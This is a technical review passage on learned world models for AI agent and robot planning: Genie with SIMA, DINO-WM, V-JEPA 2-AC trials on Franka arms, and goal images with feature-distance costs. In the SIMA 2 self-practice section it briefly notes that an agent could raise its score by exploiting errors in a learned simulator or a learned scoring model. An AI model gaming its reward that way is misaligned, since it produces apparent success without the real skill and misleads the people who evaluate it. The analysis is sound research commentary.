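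Parker-Holder and Fruchter repeated the test in Genie 3, giving SIMA several goals in each generated world. One goal, in a warehouse, was "walk to the packed red forklift", according to TechCrunch's report *DeepMind thinks its new Genie 3 world model presents a stepping stone* (2025). Only SIMA received the instruction. It sent movements to Genie 3, which generated the next frames and, as Parker-Holder and Fruchter put it, "is not aware of the agent's goal". Genie 3 is like the world model in the planning formula in this respect, since the goal there affects only the cost term. If SIMA turns the wrong way, nothing in the setup makes Genie 3 more likely to generate a forklift there.

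SIMA goes directly from the frames and the instruction to the next key press, without planning by search, and Genie 3 takes the place of the real world. The Tech Portal's *Google newly released Genie 3 can create virtual environments from text prompts* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind used Genie 3 to train SIMA, and that SIMA succeeded "through planning". Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe only a test of whether the generated worlds are suitable for training agents in future.

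Genie 2 can generate different futures from the same starting frame depending on the player's actions, which is the main ability a search requires. Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues show this in several videos and present it as a way to produce varied experience for training. Neither they nor Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe a planner that scores such futures against a goal.

Both announcements show selected clips without giving the number of attempts or the success rate, so readers can't tell whether SIMA reaches the forklift nearly every time or one time in ten.

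SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, is a version of Google's Gemini Flash-Lite model trained further on recordings of people playing games. The SIMA Team's technical report, *SIMA 2* (2025), gives detailed results for ordinary games. The agent succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA in the games it was trained on, and it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories in Minecraft, which was not in its training. Without the extra training, Flash-Lite succeeded in only 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro model in 7.0%.

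There is much less evidence about Genie 3. The SIMA Team used it to generate photorealistic streets and landscapes, and found that SIMA 2 could go to particular points of interest in them, performing well "particularly at navigation-based tasks". They call this evaluation qualitative and report neither a success rate nor the number of attempts. Because SIMA 2 learned its skills only in games and research simulators, the results are reasonable evidence that these skills carry over to realistic images. They are weaker evidence about Genie, because for an agent to walk toward a visible landmark, the model only has to keep the scene stable and shift it correctly as the viewpoint moves. It doesn't have to predict how objects fall, slide or break.

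SIMA 2 can also practise on its own. One Gemini model proposes tasks, another scores video of its attempts from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success, and SIMA 2 then trains on the scored attempts. In ASKA, a Viking survival game absent from its earlier training, its scores on a fixed set of tasks rose steadily and in some cases passed those of human players. Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), reports that the method also worked in worlds generated by Genie, but gives no figures. Unlike in ASKA, where a game engine determines what happens, learned models produce both the events and the score in a Genie world, so an agent could raise its score by exploiting errors in either one, as a policy trained in UniSim could.

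Waymo, the self-driving car company, also adopted Genie 3 for simulation in February 2026, using it to build a specialised world model for autonomous driving, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*, which cites Wikipedia for this. Such a simulator can present driving software with many situations, but using it this way is not planning by search.

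### Genie 4 and the robot that plays checkers

Google DeepMind's most direct attempt to connect Genie with robots is a demonstration released with Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. Gemini 4 Argon, a large model, writes a detailed plan for a task, and the system passes the steps to Genie 4 as text captions while Genie 4 generates the video. In the clip, Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo plays checkers. Google DeepMind calls the result "an infinite playground for robotics simulations".

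In the SIMA tests, Genie received movements and predicted their results. Here it receives a description of what should happen next, so part of the goal is now in the world model's input.

This makes the video likely to show success, because a caption, unlike a motor command, contains information about the outcome. Suppose a robot reaches for a checkers piece in 100 training clips, always with the same motor command, and lifts the piece in 60 clips but fumbles it in 40. A model that takes the motor command as input should learn that the command works 60% of the time. Suppose people then caption 57 of the successes, and by mistake 3 of the failures, "the robot picks up the piece". The robot lifts the piece in 57 of the 60 clips with this caption, so a model that takes the caption as input should show a successful grasp 95% of the time, even though the robot is no better at grasping.

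The size of the effect depends on the caption's wording. "The robot reaches for the piece" leaves the outcome more open than "the robot picks up the piece". A generator can also fail to follow its caption. Google DeepMind has not described the captions in Genie 4's training data, so outsiders can't say how often the model would show a failed grasp when the caption describes a successful one.

A planner may be unable to tell good plans from bad ones if the world model shows both succeeding. Suppose Argon writes two plans for the same move, and one requires the robot to lean farther over the board than its balance allows. If Genie 4 follows the captions, both videos end with the piece on the right square, so a score computed from the last frame can't distinguish the plans. The sink that UniSim added for "wash hands" was an extreme case of this problem.

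Other parts of Genie 4 may strengthen the tendency. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026) reports that another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, can divide a task into steps while the world is running, check whether each step was completed correctly, and change its plan if something unexpected happens. This is useful to someone who wants a scene to unfold as described, but in a planning test, continually steering the simulation toward the next step could hide the failures the test is supposed to reveal.

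There is no sign that a real robot carried out the checkers plan. Google DeepMind calls the experiment an early exploration and mentions no physical run. La Nación's *Google DeepMind presentó Genie 4, su nuevo motor de simulación de mundos* reports that the company tested Genie 4 with Gemini Robotics and the Apollo humanoid, which could be read as a hardware test, but the Free Press Journal says the purpose is to rehearse robot scenarios in simulation before trying them in the real world.

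In July, Google DeepMind (2026) showed a different model, Gemini Robotics 2, controlling the whole body of a real Apollo 2 robot. Asked to put a watering can in a bin, the robot walked to a table and picked up the can. Gemini Robotics 2 outputs robot movements, but the checkers demonstration produced a video, so Apollo would still need an inverse-dynamics model or something similar to turn the video into movements and play the game.

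### Errors in generated worlds

Bruce and colleagues acknowledge that the first Genie could produce unrealistic futures. Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues published some of Genie 2's failures as outtakes. In one, a ghost appears in a garden although the player has done nothing. In another, a character who is supposed to snowboard gets up and does parkour. Both failures would cause trouble for a planner. If a ghost can appear without any action, two predicted futures may differ for reasons unrelated to the actions the planner is comparing. The snowboarding failure is the opposite, because the player acts but the model continues with a different activity.

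TechCrunch noticed a less obvious error in a Genie 3 clip of a skier racing down a mountain. The snow around the skier does not move as it should. The video still looks convincing, and it would probably do for testing whether an agent can find its way to the bottom. But it would be no use for planning a turn, because the force that turns a skier comes from the snow.

The first limitation Google DeepMind lists for Genie 4 is that details drift and objects do not stay as they were. The problem gets worse in longer simulations, after several complicated text edits, and when the user moves around a scene. Checkers is hard for such a model because if a piece vanishes while the robot's arm covers it, every later move the planner considers starts from the wrong position. Complex interactions between users, several independent agents and their shared surroundings also remain an open problem, as they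 were for Genie 3.

Genie 4 cannot reproduce real places with perfect accuracy either. Google has worked on this. heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs* reports that the company announced an extension that builds worlds from Street View images, and that the Genie researchers are thinking mainly of robotics and disaster simulation. An agent learning general skills may not need an exact copy of any street or kitchen, and could even benefit from practising in many invented ones. But a robot planning its next movement needs a prediction for the kitchen it is in, including the cup at the edge of the table.

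## Choosing a model that predicts features: DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2 on robot arms

To plan its next movement, a robot has to predict where a cup on the table will end up, but not every reflection on the cup. A video generator has to predict both. In an example from Assran and colleagues, a model that generates pixels has to place every blade of grass in a field, even though nobody can predict where each one will be. When a model predicts features instead, the encoder can leave out details that are unpredictable or useless.

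In *Back to the Features*, Baldassarre, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) tested how well both kinds of model predict what a video will show half a second later. A simple classifier outlined the objects in each prediction, and the score was the overlap with the true outlines, from 0 to 100. On VSPW, a varied collection of videos, their feature-predicting model DINO-world scored 47.0. A much larger version of Nvidia's video generator Cosmos scored 40.7, slightly below the 42.1 from reusing the last frame as the prediction. On street scenes filmed from cars, DINO-world scored 55.1, Cosmos scored 45.9, and reusing the last frame scored 39.7. The test favoured DINO-world somewhat, because the classifier was trained on the type of features that DINO-world predicts, while the frames from Cosmos had to go through an encoder first.

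### What the features can leave out

An encoder can also leave out something the planner needs. If it gives a full cup and an empty one nearly the same vector, the planner can't distinguish a plan that spills the coffee from one that doesn't. Fung and colleagues argue more generally that these models are useful only to the extent that their features capture the causes and effects that matter in the task.

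Training can make the problem worse. When an encoder and a predictor are trained together only to reduce prediction error, they can bring the error to zero by giving every image the same vector. The predictions are then always right but carry no information, a failure researchers call collapse. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) describes two common remedies. One is to use an encoder already trained for another purpose, and the other is to add a penalty to the training objective that rules out identical vectors.

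Features that have not collapsed can still be poor for planning. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes encoders, trained with such a penalty, that omit physical quantities the planner needs. Teaching the encoder those quantities directly raised planning success, especially when training data were scarce, but ordinary video is not labeled with them. Hu and colleagues describe a related problem with using the distance between features as the planner's cost function. This distance may not reflect an object's position or orientation, which determine whether a robot has moved it correctly. They changed how the features are arranged, which improved planning in manipulation and navigation.

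### DINO-WM: planning with a ready-made encoder

In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) avoided collapse by keeping the encoder's weights fixed. They used DINOv2, which Meta had already trained on a large collection of images, and trained only a network that predicts how its features change. DINOv2 divides an image into small squares, called patches, and computes a vector for each one, so the features record roughly where things are, which a single vector for the whole image might not.

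The prediction network receives the features of the last few frames, with the robot's action attached to the vector of every patch. It predicts the features of all the patches in the next frame together. Training minimizes the squared difference between this prediction and the features DINOv2 computes from the real next frame. A separate decoder can turn the predicted features into pictures for people to inspect, but the planner doesn't use it. When Zhou and colleagues also trained the prediction network on the decoder's errors, performance got worse.

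To plan, the user supplies a photograph of the goal. DINOv2 encodes it as z_g, and the cost is

C = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖²,

where ẑ_T is the set of features predicted after the last action. The planner searches for a low-cost sequence with the cross-entropy method and replans as it goes. This requires no rewards, expert demonstrations or inverse-dynamics model. It does require recordings with actions from the kind of environment in which the model will plan, because DINOv2 has learned about images but not about what a particular arm does.

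Zhou and colleagues tested DINO-WM in six simulated environments. The tasks were moving through mazes, getting past walls, pushing a T-shaped block, moving a robot arm to a position, handling a rope, and gathering loose particles into a square. Every trial had an arbitrary starting state and a randomly chosen goal image, so the model could not rely on having practised a fixed task. On the hardest tasks, Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of 45% over earlier world models in reaching the goal. DINO-WM also did better than earlier models when the maze layout or the shape of the pushed object varied.

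However, a low predicted cost does not guarantee success. Researchers have since found plans that DINO-WM predicts will reach the goal but that fail when executed.

### Testing whether video pretraining helps

DINO-WM's encoder was pretrained on still images, and its prediction network had to learn all of its dynamics from recordings of the environment. Baldassarre and colleagues asked whether planning would improve if the prediction network were first trained on ordinary video. They trained DINO-world on about 66 million web videos, without actions, to predict the DINOv2 features of later frames. They then added small "action blocks" to the network. These blocks have no effect at first, so training on recordings with actions starts from the pretrained predictions and gradually teaches the network how actions change them.

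They compared three versions in simulation. The first started from random weights. The second kept the pretrained network frozen and trained only the action blocks. The third continued training the whole pretrained network. All three used the same frozen image encoder, so the differences come from the network that predicts motion. The table gives the share of 512 episodes in which the planner succeeded.

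| Prediction network | Push-T | Wall | PointMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 46.9% | 87.1% | 59.4% |
| Pretrained and frozen, action blocks trained | 49.4% | 91.1% | 61.6% |
| Pretrained, then fully trained | 59.4% | 93.8% | 68.7% |

Pretraining followed by full training was best everywhere. Its lead of 12.5 percentage points over training from scratch on Push-T is about four standard errors with this many episodes, so it is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of starts and goals. The episodes don't measure how much retraining each network would change the results. The frozen network gained only 2.5 points on Push-T and 2.2 on PointMaze, each less than one standard error. General knowledge of how videos continue therefore seems to help, but mainly when further training can adapt it to the environment.

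These environments don't look much like web video, and Baldassarre and colleagues expect pretraining to help more in realistic scenes. They leave real-world planning to future work. In their tests on street scenes, the predictions became inaccurate as the forecast approached one second.

### V-JEPA 2: learning to fill in missing video

Like DINO-world, V-JEPA 2 learns from video before it learns about actions, but it transfers the encoder rather than the predictor. It learns a new encoder from video, then trains a network from scratch to predict the effects of a robot's actions, whereas DINO-world uses an existing encoder and learns to predict motion from video.

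The method goes back to V-JEPA, introduced in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), which found that predicting features was enough, without any other training objective, to learn useful representations of video. During training, V-JEPA 2 divides a clip into small blocks, each two frames long and 16 by 16 pixels in size, and hides some of them. The encoder processes the visible blocks, and a predictor estimates the features of the hidden ones from their positions. The training objective is to minimize

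‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁.

x is the clip with blocks missing, and y is the complete clip. E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and Δ marks the positions of the missing blocks. The bars with subscript 1 denote the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers. Ē is a copy of the encoder that changes slowly because its weights are a running average of E's. The stop-gradient, "sg", keeps training from adjusting Ē to make the target easier to predict. Together, the slow copy and the stop-gradient prevent collapse, because the encoder can't make both sides of the formula constant at once.

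Assran and colleagues trained an encoder with one billion parameters on 22 million samples, mostly video, from five public sources. Tutorial videos from the HowTo100M collection made up about 32% of what the model saw during training, and still images, each repeated to form a motionless clip, made up 25%. They filtered a large YouTube collection to keep scenes that resembled several smaller, hand-assembled datasets. This filtering improved recognition accuracy by 1.4 points in a smaller model.

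V-JEPA 2 evaluates its encoder by how well a small added network can use the encoder's features to classify what happens in a video. More data, a larger model, longer training and larger clips raised average accuracy over six tests by four points, to 88.2%. The encoder's lead over DINOv2 was largest on tests where motion matters. On Something-Something v2, a collection of short videos of people handling objects, V-JEPA 2 scored up to 77.3% and DINOv2 scored 50.7%.

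These scores are less informative about planning than they seem, because the planner's version of V-JEPA 2 encodes each frame separately and doesn't use the encoder's ability to combine frames. The network after the encoder has to infer the motion.

### Adding the robot's actions

That network, V-JEPA 2-AC (AC stands for "action-conditioned"), has about 300 million parameters and learns on top of the frozen encoder. Assran and colleagues trained it on under 62 hours of Droid, a dataset of people operating Franka robot arms by remote control. They cut the video into four-second clips at four frames per second. They call it unlabelled because they used no rewards, task names or records of which attempts succeeded. But the recordings include seven numbers for each frame, which give the gripper's position, orientation and opening. The action is the change in these numbers from one frame to the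 next. Failed attempts are useful too, as with IRASim.

The first of the two training losses is

L_teacher = (1/15) Σₖ ‖P(a₁…aₖ, s₁…sₖ, z₁…zₖ) − zₖ₊₁‖₁,

where z is the features of a frame, s the state of the gripper, a the action, and k runs from 1 to 15. P is now the new action-conditioned network. This is called teacher forcing, because the network always receives the real features of the earlier frames, even where its own predictions of them were wrong.

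In a rollout, errors in the network's own predictions could make its inputs unlike anything it met in training. The second loss prepares it for this:

L_rollout = ‖P(a₁, a₂; s₁, z₁) − z₃‖₁.

The network predicts the second frame from the first, then uses that prediction to predict the third. The loss measures the difference between the predicted and real third frames. Training minimizes the sum of both losses. The rollout covers only two steps, or half a second of video, so training gives the network little exposure to errors that build up over a longer time.

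The loss also affects how the model handles uncertain outcomes. Suppose closing the gripper in a certain way lifts a cup in 60 of 100 recordings, and one feature is 1 when the cup is in the air and 0 when it is on the table. If the network can't tell the cases apart in advance, squared error, which DINO-WM uses, is lowest when the network predicts 0.6. Absolute error, which V-JEPA 2-AC uses, is lowest when it predicts 1, so the planner can score a grasp that fails 40% of the time as if it always succeeded. Wang and colleagues describe a variant of JEPA that represents several possible futures, but so far its developers have studied it only through theory and toy experiments.

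To see what V-JEPA 2-AC had learned, Assran and colleagues trained a decoder to turn its features back into images. They then ran the same arm movement through the model twice. The cup moved with the arm when the gripper was closed on it and stayed where it was when the gripper was open. In a comparison with a real recording, the predicted cup ended slightly too low.

The planner compares the predicted features with those of a goal photograph, z_g, as in DINO-WM, but uses the L1 distance:

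E(a₁…a_T) = ‖P(a₁…a_T; sₖ, zₖ) − z_g‖₁,

where zₖ and sₖ are the present features and gripper state. In the trials, the planner looked only one action ahead.

This cost weights every image patch equally. If the arm covers 40 of a frame's 256 patches and the cup covers 4, a plan that moves the arm to the right place but not the cup can still match most of the goal image.

### Trials in two laboratories

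Assran and colleagues tested the planner on Franka arms in two labs that do not appear in Droid, without collecting any training data there. They used a single low-resolution camera and did not measure its position relative to the arm. They compared the planner with Octo, a policy already pretrained on more than a million recorded robot attempts. They trained Octo further on all of Droid to reach goal images, while V-JEPA 2-AC learned from only 23,000 Droid recordings.

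Each method had ten trials per task in each lab, with objects and starting positions varied between trials. For pick-and-place, the user supplied two intermediate images as well as the final goal.

| Task | Octo, average | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 1 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 | V-JEPA 2-AC, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 30% | 20% | 25% |
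| Reach while holding a cup | 15% | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Reach while holding a box | 70% | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Pick and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Pick and place a box | 10% | 80% | 50% | 65% |

Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a success rate. If a robot succeeds in 8 of 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. The difference between the two labs' success rates with the box, 80% and 50%, could easily be due to chance.

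The comparison with Octo is firmer. If each model's underlying success rate is the same in both labs, V-JEPA 2-AC's 16 successes in 20 cup placements give an interval of about 56% to 94%, and Octo's 3 in 20 give about 3% to 38%. These intervals don't overlap, nor do those for placing the box. The models show no real difference in reaching with the box in hand. The intervals apply only to more trials of the same kind, and the rates might change with a different cup or table.

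In the table, the robot succeeded in 65% of trials when it had to pick up the box and place it, but in only 25% when it just had to grasp it. This is odd because placing the box requires grasping it first. The tasks used different goal images, and both this and chance may explain some of the difference. The 25% is not a reliable upper limit on success at tasks that require a grasp.

Assran and colleagues attribute many failures to the objects' shapes. The robot usually picked up the cup by putting one finger inside and gripping the rim, so a slightly inaccurate move missed the rim. The box offered more places to grip, but the fingers had to open wide enough to fit around it.

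The trials compared complete systems, so they do not show how much the million hours of video contributed. Testing the same action-conditioned network on another encoder, such as DINOv2, would be a better test of that. The trials also do not show that planning beats policies in general, since Octo was the only policy in the comparison.

### The same task with a video generator

Assran and colleagues also had Cosmos plan the robot's actions, which they believe nobody had reported before. They took a seven-billion-parameter version that Nvidia had trained on 20 million hours of video and trained it further on Droid, with the robot's actions as input. They planned one action ahead with both models, using the cross-entropy method and the same type of graphics card.

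With Cosmos, the planner took four minutes to try 800 candidate actions (80 samples in each of 10 rounds), or 0.3 seconds per candidate. With V-JEPA 2-AC, it tried 8,000 candidates (800 samples in each of 10 rounds) in 16 seconds, or 2 milliseconds per candidate, which is 150 times faster.

V-JEPA 2-AC is faster than Cosmos because it is a much smaller network and predicts a frame in one pass, while Cosmos, a diffusion model, needs several. Predicting features instead of pixels does not reduce how many numbers the model has to predict. V-JEPA 2's features for one frame form a grid of 16 by 16 patches with 1,408 numbers each, about 360,000 in all, while the frame itself has fewer than 200,000 colour values.

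The full pick-and-place schedule has 18 actions, so planning takes 72 minutes with Cosmos and just under five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC. Even with V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot has to stand still for 16 seconds before each action, which would be too slow to catch a cup that has started to tip.

Cosmos reached the target position in 80% of trials and grasped the box in 20%, the same rate as V-JEPA 2-AC in the same lab. It never grasped the cup, which V-JEPA 2-AC did in 60% of trials. Cosmos also never completed a pick-and-place task, while V-JEPA 2-AC placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 50%. The difference between 0% and 80% is clear with ten trials each.

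The reason for the difference is less clear, because Cosmos had only a tenth as many candidates as V-JEPA 2-AC. Giving Cosmos all 8,000 would have taken 40 minutes per action. Limiting V-JEPA 2-AC to 800 would have taken less than two seconds per action, and would have shown whether it performs better because its predictions are better or because it can search more candidates.

The cost function may also have put Cosmos at a disadvantage, because the planner compared each model's prediction with the goal in that model's own feature space. Video generators like Cosmos use an encoder designed to compress images for a decoder to restore, and two images can be close in such a space without showing similar situations. When Baldassarre and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with a compression encoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the score for outlining objects on VSPW fell from 46.8 to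 1.5. That test used a different encoder and a different task, but Cosmos might have planned better with a better cost function and the same predictions.

### Camera position and the size of each move

A command might move the robot 5 cm along its x-axis, but V-JEPA 2-AC's input doesn't specify which way that axis points in the image. The model has to infer the direction from the picture, often with the robot's base out of view. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand and kept one that worked well for every trial, so the success rates apply to a favourable position. They also tried training on both the left and right cameras in Droid, but performance fell when the model's input didn't identify the camera.

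To measure how much the camera's position matters, they then moved the camera around the table, from roughly 35 to 85 degrees away from the robot's base, and recorded 200 random movements at each position. For every pair of neighbouring frames, they compared the robot's real movement with the movement V-JEPA 2-AC rated best for getting from the first image to the second. The two differed mainly by a rotation, whose angle changed almost linearly with the camera's position.

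Replanning makes up for much of this error. Suppose the gripper is 10 cm from its goal and the planned move of 5 cm is 30 degrees off. The gripper still gets closer, ending 6.2 cm from the goal instead of 5. In the three reaching tasks that Assran and colleagues plotted, the gripper got closer with every move and ended within 4 cm of the goal. But an error of 4 cm is far too large when one finger has to go inside a cup.

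Because the error is mostly a rotation, the robot could correct it by making some random movements, calculating the rotation between the inferred and real movements, and applying that rotation to later commands. This would require no human labels. Assran and colleagues propose this method but did not use it in their trials.

The model can also misjudge the length of a move. In one reaching task, Assran and colleagues plotted the cost of many possible moves. The cost was lowest for a move of about 5 cm in the right direction, but matching the goal image required a move of 10 cm. They take the plot as evidence that the model predicts the effects of actions reasonably well, and they note that the cost changes smoothly, which helps the search. If every move covered only half the remaining distance, that distance would shrink from 10 cm to 5, 2.5 and 1.25, so a robot that replans would approach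 the goal slowly.

Finally, the planner could not consider large moves. Assran and colleagues capped each action because large ones are rare in the training data and the models predict them less reliably. The paper describes the cap as an "L1-Ball of radius 0.075", which would mean that the distances moved along the three axes could total at most 7.5 cm, so no move could be longer than that. But the paper gives the maximum as about 13 cm, which fits a separate limit of 7.5 cm on each axis, since √3 × 7.5 is 13.0. Either limit rules out the 10 cm move in the example, because that move lies along a single axis.

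### V-JEPA 2.1 and hidden physical properties

Grasping also depends on how precisely the features encode an object's position. If the camera shows a metre of table from left to right, each of the 16 patches across the image covers about 6 cm. A cup 2 cm out of place may stay within the same patches, and the planner can then detect the error only if the patch vectors encode where the cup lies within each patch.

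*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley et al., 2026) changed the pretraining to get more detailed features. In V-JEPA 2, the loss covers only the hidden parts of the video, so the encoder isn't directly trained to describe each visible part accurately. According to TechTalks' *Why Meta's V-JEPA 2.1 model is a massive step forward* (2026), the new version applies the loss to both visible and hidden parts, which ties each vector more closely to its own place and time in the video. It also applies the loss at several intermediate layers of the encoder, so that local detail is more likely to reach the output.

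Two blocks may look identical but differ in how easily they turn, bounce or slide, and better features can't reveal a difference the camera doesn't capture. In *IMPULSE*, Jin and Chou (2026) studied this with T-shaped blocks in a two-dimensional simulator. They trained a small network to predict V-JEPA 2 features after a push, and gave it eight numbers summarizing how the same block had responded to three earlier test pushes. On 512 new blocks, these numbers reduced the prediction error one second ahead by 11.6% to 12.8% compared with the same network without them. The numbers made no difference after 0.2 seconds, when the pusher had barely touched the block.

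Jin and Chou found that how the network receives this information also matters. With a standard design, even the exact values of inertia, bounce and friction lowered the error by only 6.9% to 7.8%. Adding a component that converts the block's expected position and angle into V-JEPA 2 features made the benefit about three times as large. They tested their own predictor, which has about 1.2 million parameters including these additions, in simulation, so the gain may differ for V-JEPA 2-AC on a real arm.

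## Stating the goal

The goal enters the planning formula only through the cost, so to set a new goal, a user has to supply whatever input the cost takes. The type of input determines which goals the user can state. V-JEPA 2-AC takes one or more photographs, while other planners take a sentence or a score from a network that evaluates success.

### A photograph as the goal

A photograph can specify a goal precisely, for example where a cup should stand and which way its handle should point. It requires no extra training, and the planner minimizes the feature distance already described.

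A photograph of the goal has to exist before the robot acts, and Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounded World Model* that someone has to take it in the same scene. Unless they edit or generate the picture, someone who wants to show a cup in the gripper must first put the gripper around the cup, which is already part of the task.

A photograph also fixes details the user may not care about. If either of two cups would do, a photograph can show only one of them on the plate. The user could supply two photographs, with features z₁ and z₂, and have the planner use the smaller distance:

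C = min(‖ẑ_T − z₁‖, ‖ẑ_T − z₂‖).

Adding the two squared distances instead would be a mistake, because the sum is lowest halfway between the two sets of features, and that midpoint may not correspond to either cup being on the plate.

Other goals aren't visible in an image of the final state. A photograph of a full cup on a table doesn't show that the planner must avoid splashing the laptop on the way. A tight screw and a loose one can look identical, so the planner can't use the distance between image features to select the tight one.

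### Three photographs for one pick-and-place

Assran and colleagues gave V-JEPA 2-AC one goal photograph for reaching, grasping, or moving an object already in the gripper. For pick-and-place they gave it three, showing the object first in the gripper, then near its destination, and finally in its final place. The planner planned toward the first for 4 steps, the second for 10, and the third for 4, switching automatically.

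A simplified example shows why the final photograph isn't enough. A cup stands at 0 cm on a rail, the gripper is at 20 cm, and the final photograph shows both at 30 cm. The cost is the sum of the gripper's and the cup's distances from 30 cm, and each move covers 10 cm.

| Action | Gripper (cm) | Cup (cm) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Move left | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Move left | 0 | 0 | 60 |
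| Close the gripper | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Carry right | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Carry right | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Carry right | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The correct plan starts by raising the cost. A planner that plans one action ahead, as V-JEPA 2-AC's did, would move right because that lowers the cost from 40 to 30. It would then stay at 30 cm with an empty gripper, since any further move raises the cost. It would choose the correct plan only if it planned at least five actions ahead. If the first goal is a photograph of the gripper around the cup at 0 cm, each move toward the cup lowers the cost, from 20 to 10 to 0.

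Assran and colleagues call such tasks "non-greedy". They note that solving them without intermediate photographs requires a longer planning horizon, which lets prediction errors build up and exponentially increases the number of possible action sequences.

The person who supplies the photographs therefore does most of what people usually call planning, by deciding that the robot should grasp the cup before moving it, where the fingers should go, and how long each stage should last. The planner finds the individual movements. Assran and colleagues compare the reaching task to visual servoing, an older technique that uses camera feedback to steer a robot toward a target. The fixed schedule assumes that each stage succeeds. If the gripper misses the cup in the first four steps, the planner still switches to the second photograph and can lower its objective function by moving the empty gripper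 toward the destination.

Later work suggests that a model can supply some of the intermediate goals. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) repeated the task on a Franka arm with only the final photograph. It used a two-level planner, in which one model proposes intermediate states and a second level searches for the movements between them. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner failed under this condition, while the two-level planner placed the cup in 70% of trials and the box in 60%. These rates are close to the 80% and 65% that V-JEPA 2-AC achieved with three photographs, although the trials were separate. The two-level planner also opened and closed drawers, which can require moving down before moving sideways.

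Both levels of that planner use the same feature space. *H-JEPA* (2026) argues that a single space must then support both predicting small movements and comparing outcomes with the goal. It instead gives each level its own space, more abstract at the higher level, and reports better results than single-level planning while using a fraction of the computation.

### When the closest features belong to the wrong outcome

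Even a good photograph helps only if outcomes closer to the goal also have features closer to the photograph's. In the earlier example, the arm covers 40 image patches and the cup covers 4. Suppose an object that is entirely out of place adds 1 to V-JEPA 2-AC's cost for each patch it covers and each patch it should cover. The cost is then 8 if only the cup is out of place and 80 if only the arm is, so the planner picks the first outcome even though the user would prefer the second.

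Hu and colleagues studied LeWorldModel, a small model that learns its encoder and predictor together from pixels. For pairs of images from five simulated tasks, they measured how well the distance between features matched the distance between the parts of the state that matter, such as a block's position and angle. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if pairs farther apart in state are always farther apart in features, and near 0 if the two distances are unrelated. They then tested SCALE, a modified model whose training encourages the two distances to agree.

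| Task | Correlation, LeWorldModel | Correlation, DINO-WM | Success, LeWorldModel | Success, SCALE | Success, state regression | Success, DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 | 0.70 | 63.9% | 68.3% | 69.1% | 51.7% |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 0.18 | 0.46 | 78.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| Cube (moving a cube) | 0.00 | 0.46 | 64.3% | 70.8% | 68.4% | 62.5% |
| Two-Room (navigation) | 0.41 | 0.85 | 82.5% | 92.7% | 83.3% | 98.2% |
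| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.50 | 80.9% | 83.4% | 78.7% | 90.4% |

The success rates are for a variant of the cross-entropy method, averaged over five search budgets and two training runs.

Hu and colleagues could accurately recover most of the relevant state from LeWorldModel's features with small added networks. The correlations are low because of how much each part of the features contributes to the distance. Suppose a feature vector has two numbers. The first has a standard deviation of 10, and the second, which encodes the block's angle, has a standard deviation of 0.1. A network can multiply the second number by 100 and read off the angle perfectly. But each number's expected contribution to the squared distance between two random images is twice its variance, which is 200 for the first and 0.02 for the second, so the planner would practically ignore the angle.

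SCALE adds the term 1 − r to the training loss, where r is the correlation between squared feature distances and squared state distances over sampled pairs of images. It takes the true states from the simulator during training and leaves the planner unchanged. The success rate rose on all five tasks, by 2.5 to 10.2 percentage points.

The "state regression" column helps explain why. In that version, Hu and colleagues trained the encoder so that an added network could predict the state from its features, without changing the distances directly. It did worse than SCALE on four tasks, including Cube, even though the state was easier to recover from its features there. On Push-T it did slightly better, but by less than the variation between test sets.

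Distances that match the state are not sufficient either. On Push-T, DINO-WM had by far the best correlation but the lowest success rate. Its prediction error relative to the spread of its features was about eight times LeWorldModel's, so the planner was probably using a reasonable distance measure to rank inaccurate predictions.

Hu and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage from a mismatched cost. If the planner picks the best-scoring of M candidates, its squared state distance from the goal exceeds that of the truly best candidate by at most

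2s √(M(1 − ρ)),

plus a term for prediction error. Here s is the standard deviation of the candidates' squared state distances from the goal, and ρ is the correlation between those distances and the corresponding distances in feature space. With 100 candidates and a correlation of 0.9, the limit is 6.3 standard deviations, so even a fairly good cost guarantees little.

SCALE also loses some generality because someone has to choose the important state variables during training, before users have stated their goals. Hu and colleagues left out velocities, so their method doesn't directly help with a goal such as setting a ball rolling at a certain speed.

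### When the features omit the object altogether

*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* describes a more severe failure called "physical representation laziness". In the test environment, the planner must move a red ball to a target without hitting a white ball that bounces on its own. LeWorldModel's features differed from image to image, so they had not collapsed. But the correlation between feature distance and ball position was 0.40 for the white ball and −0.0008 for the red one, which the planner had to move.

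Here the features did lack the information. A network trained to recover the red ball's position from them gave estimates whose correlation with the true positions was only 0.06. The training loss rewards features that the model can predict, but nothing in it requires the features to represent every object a later goal might involve.

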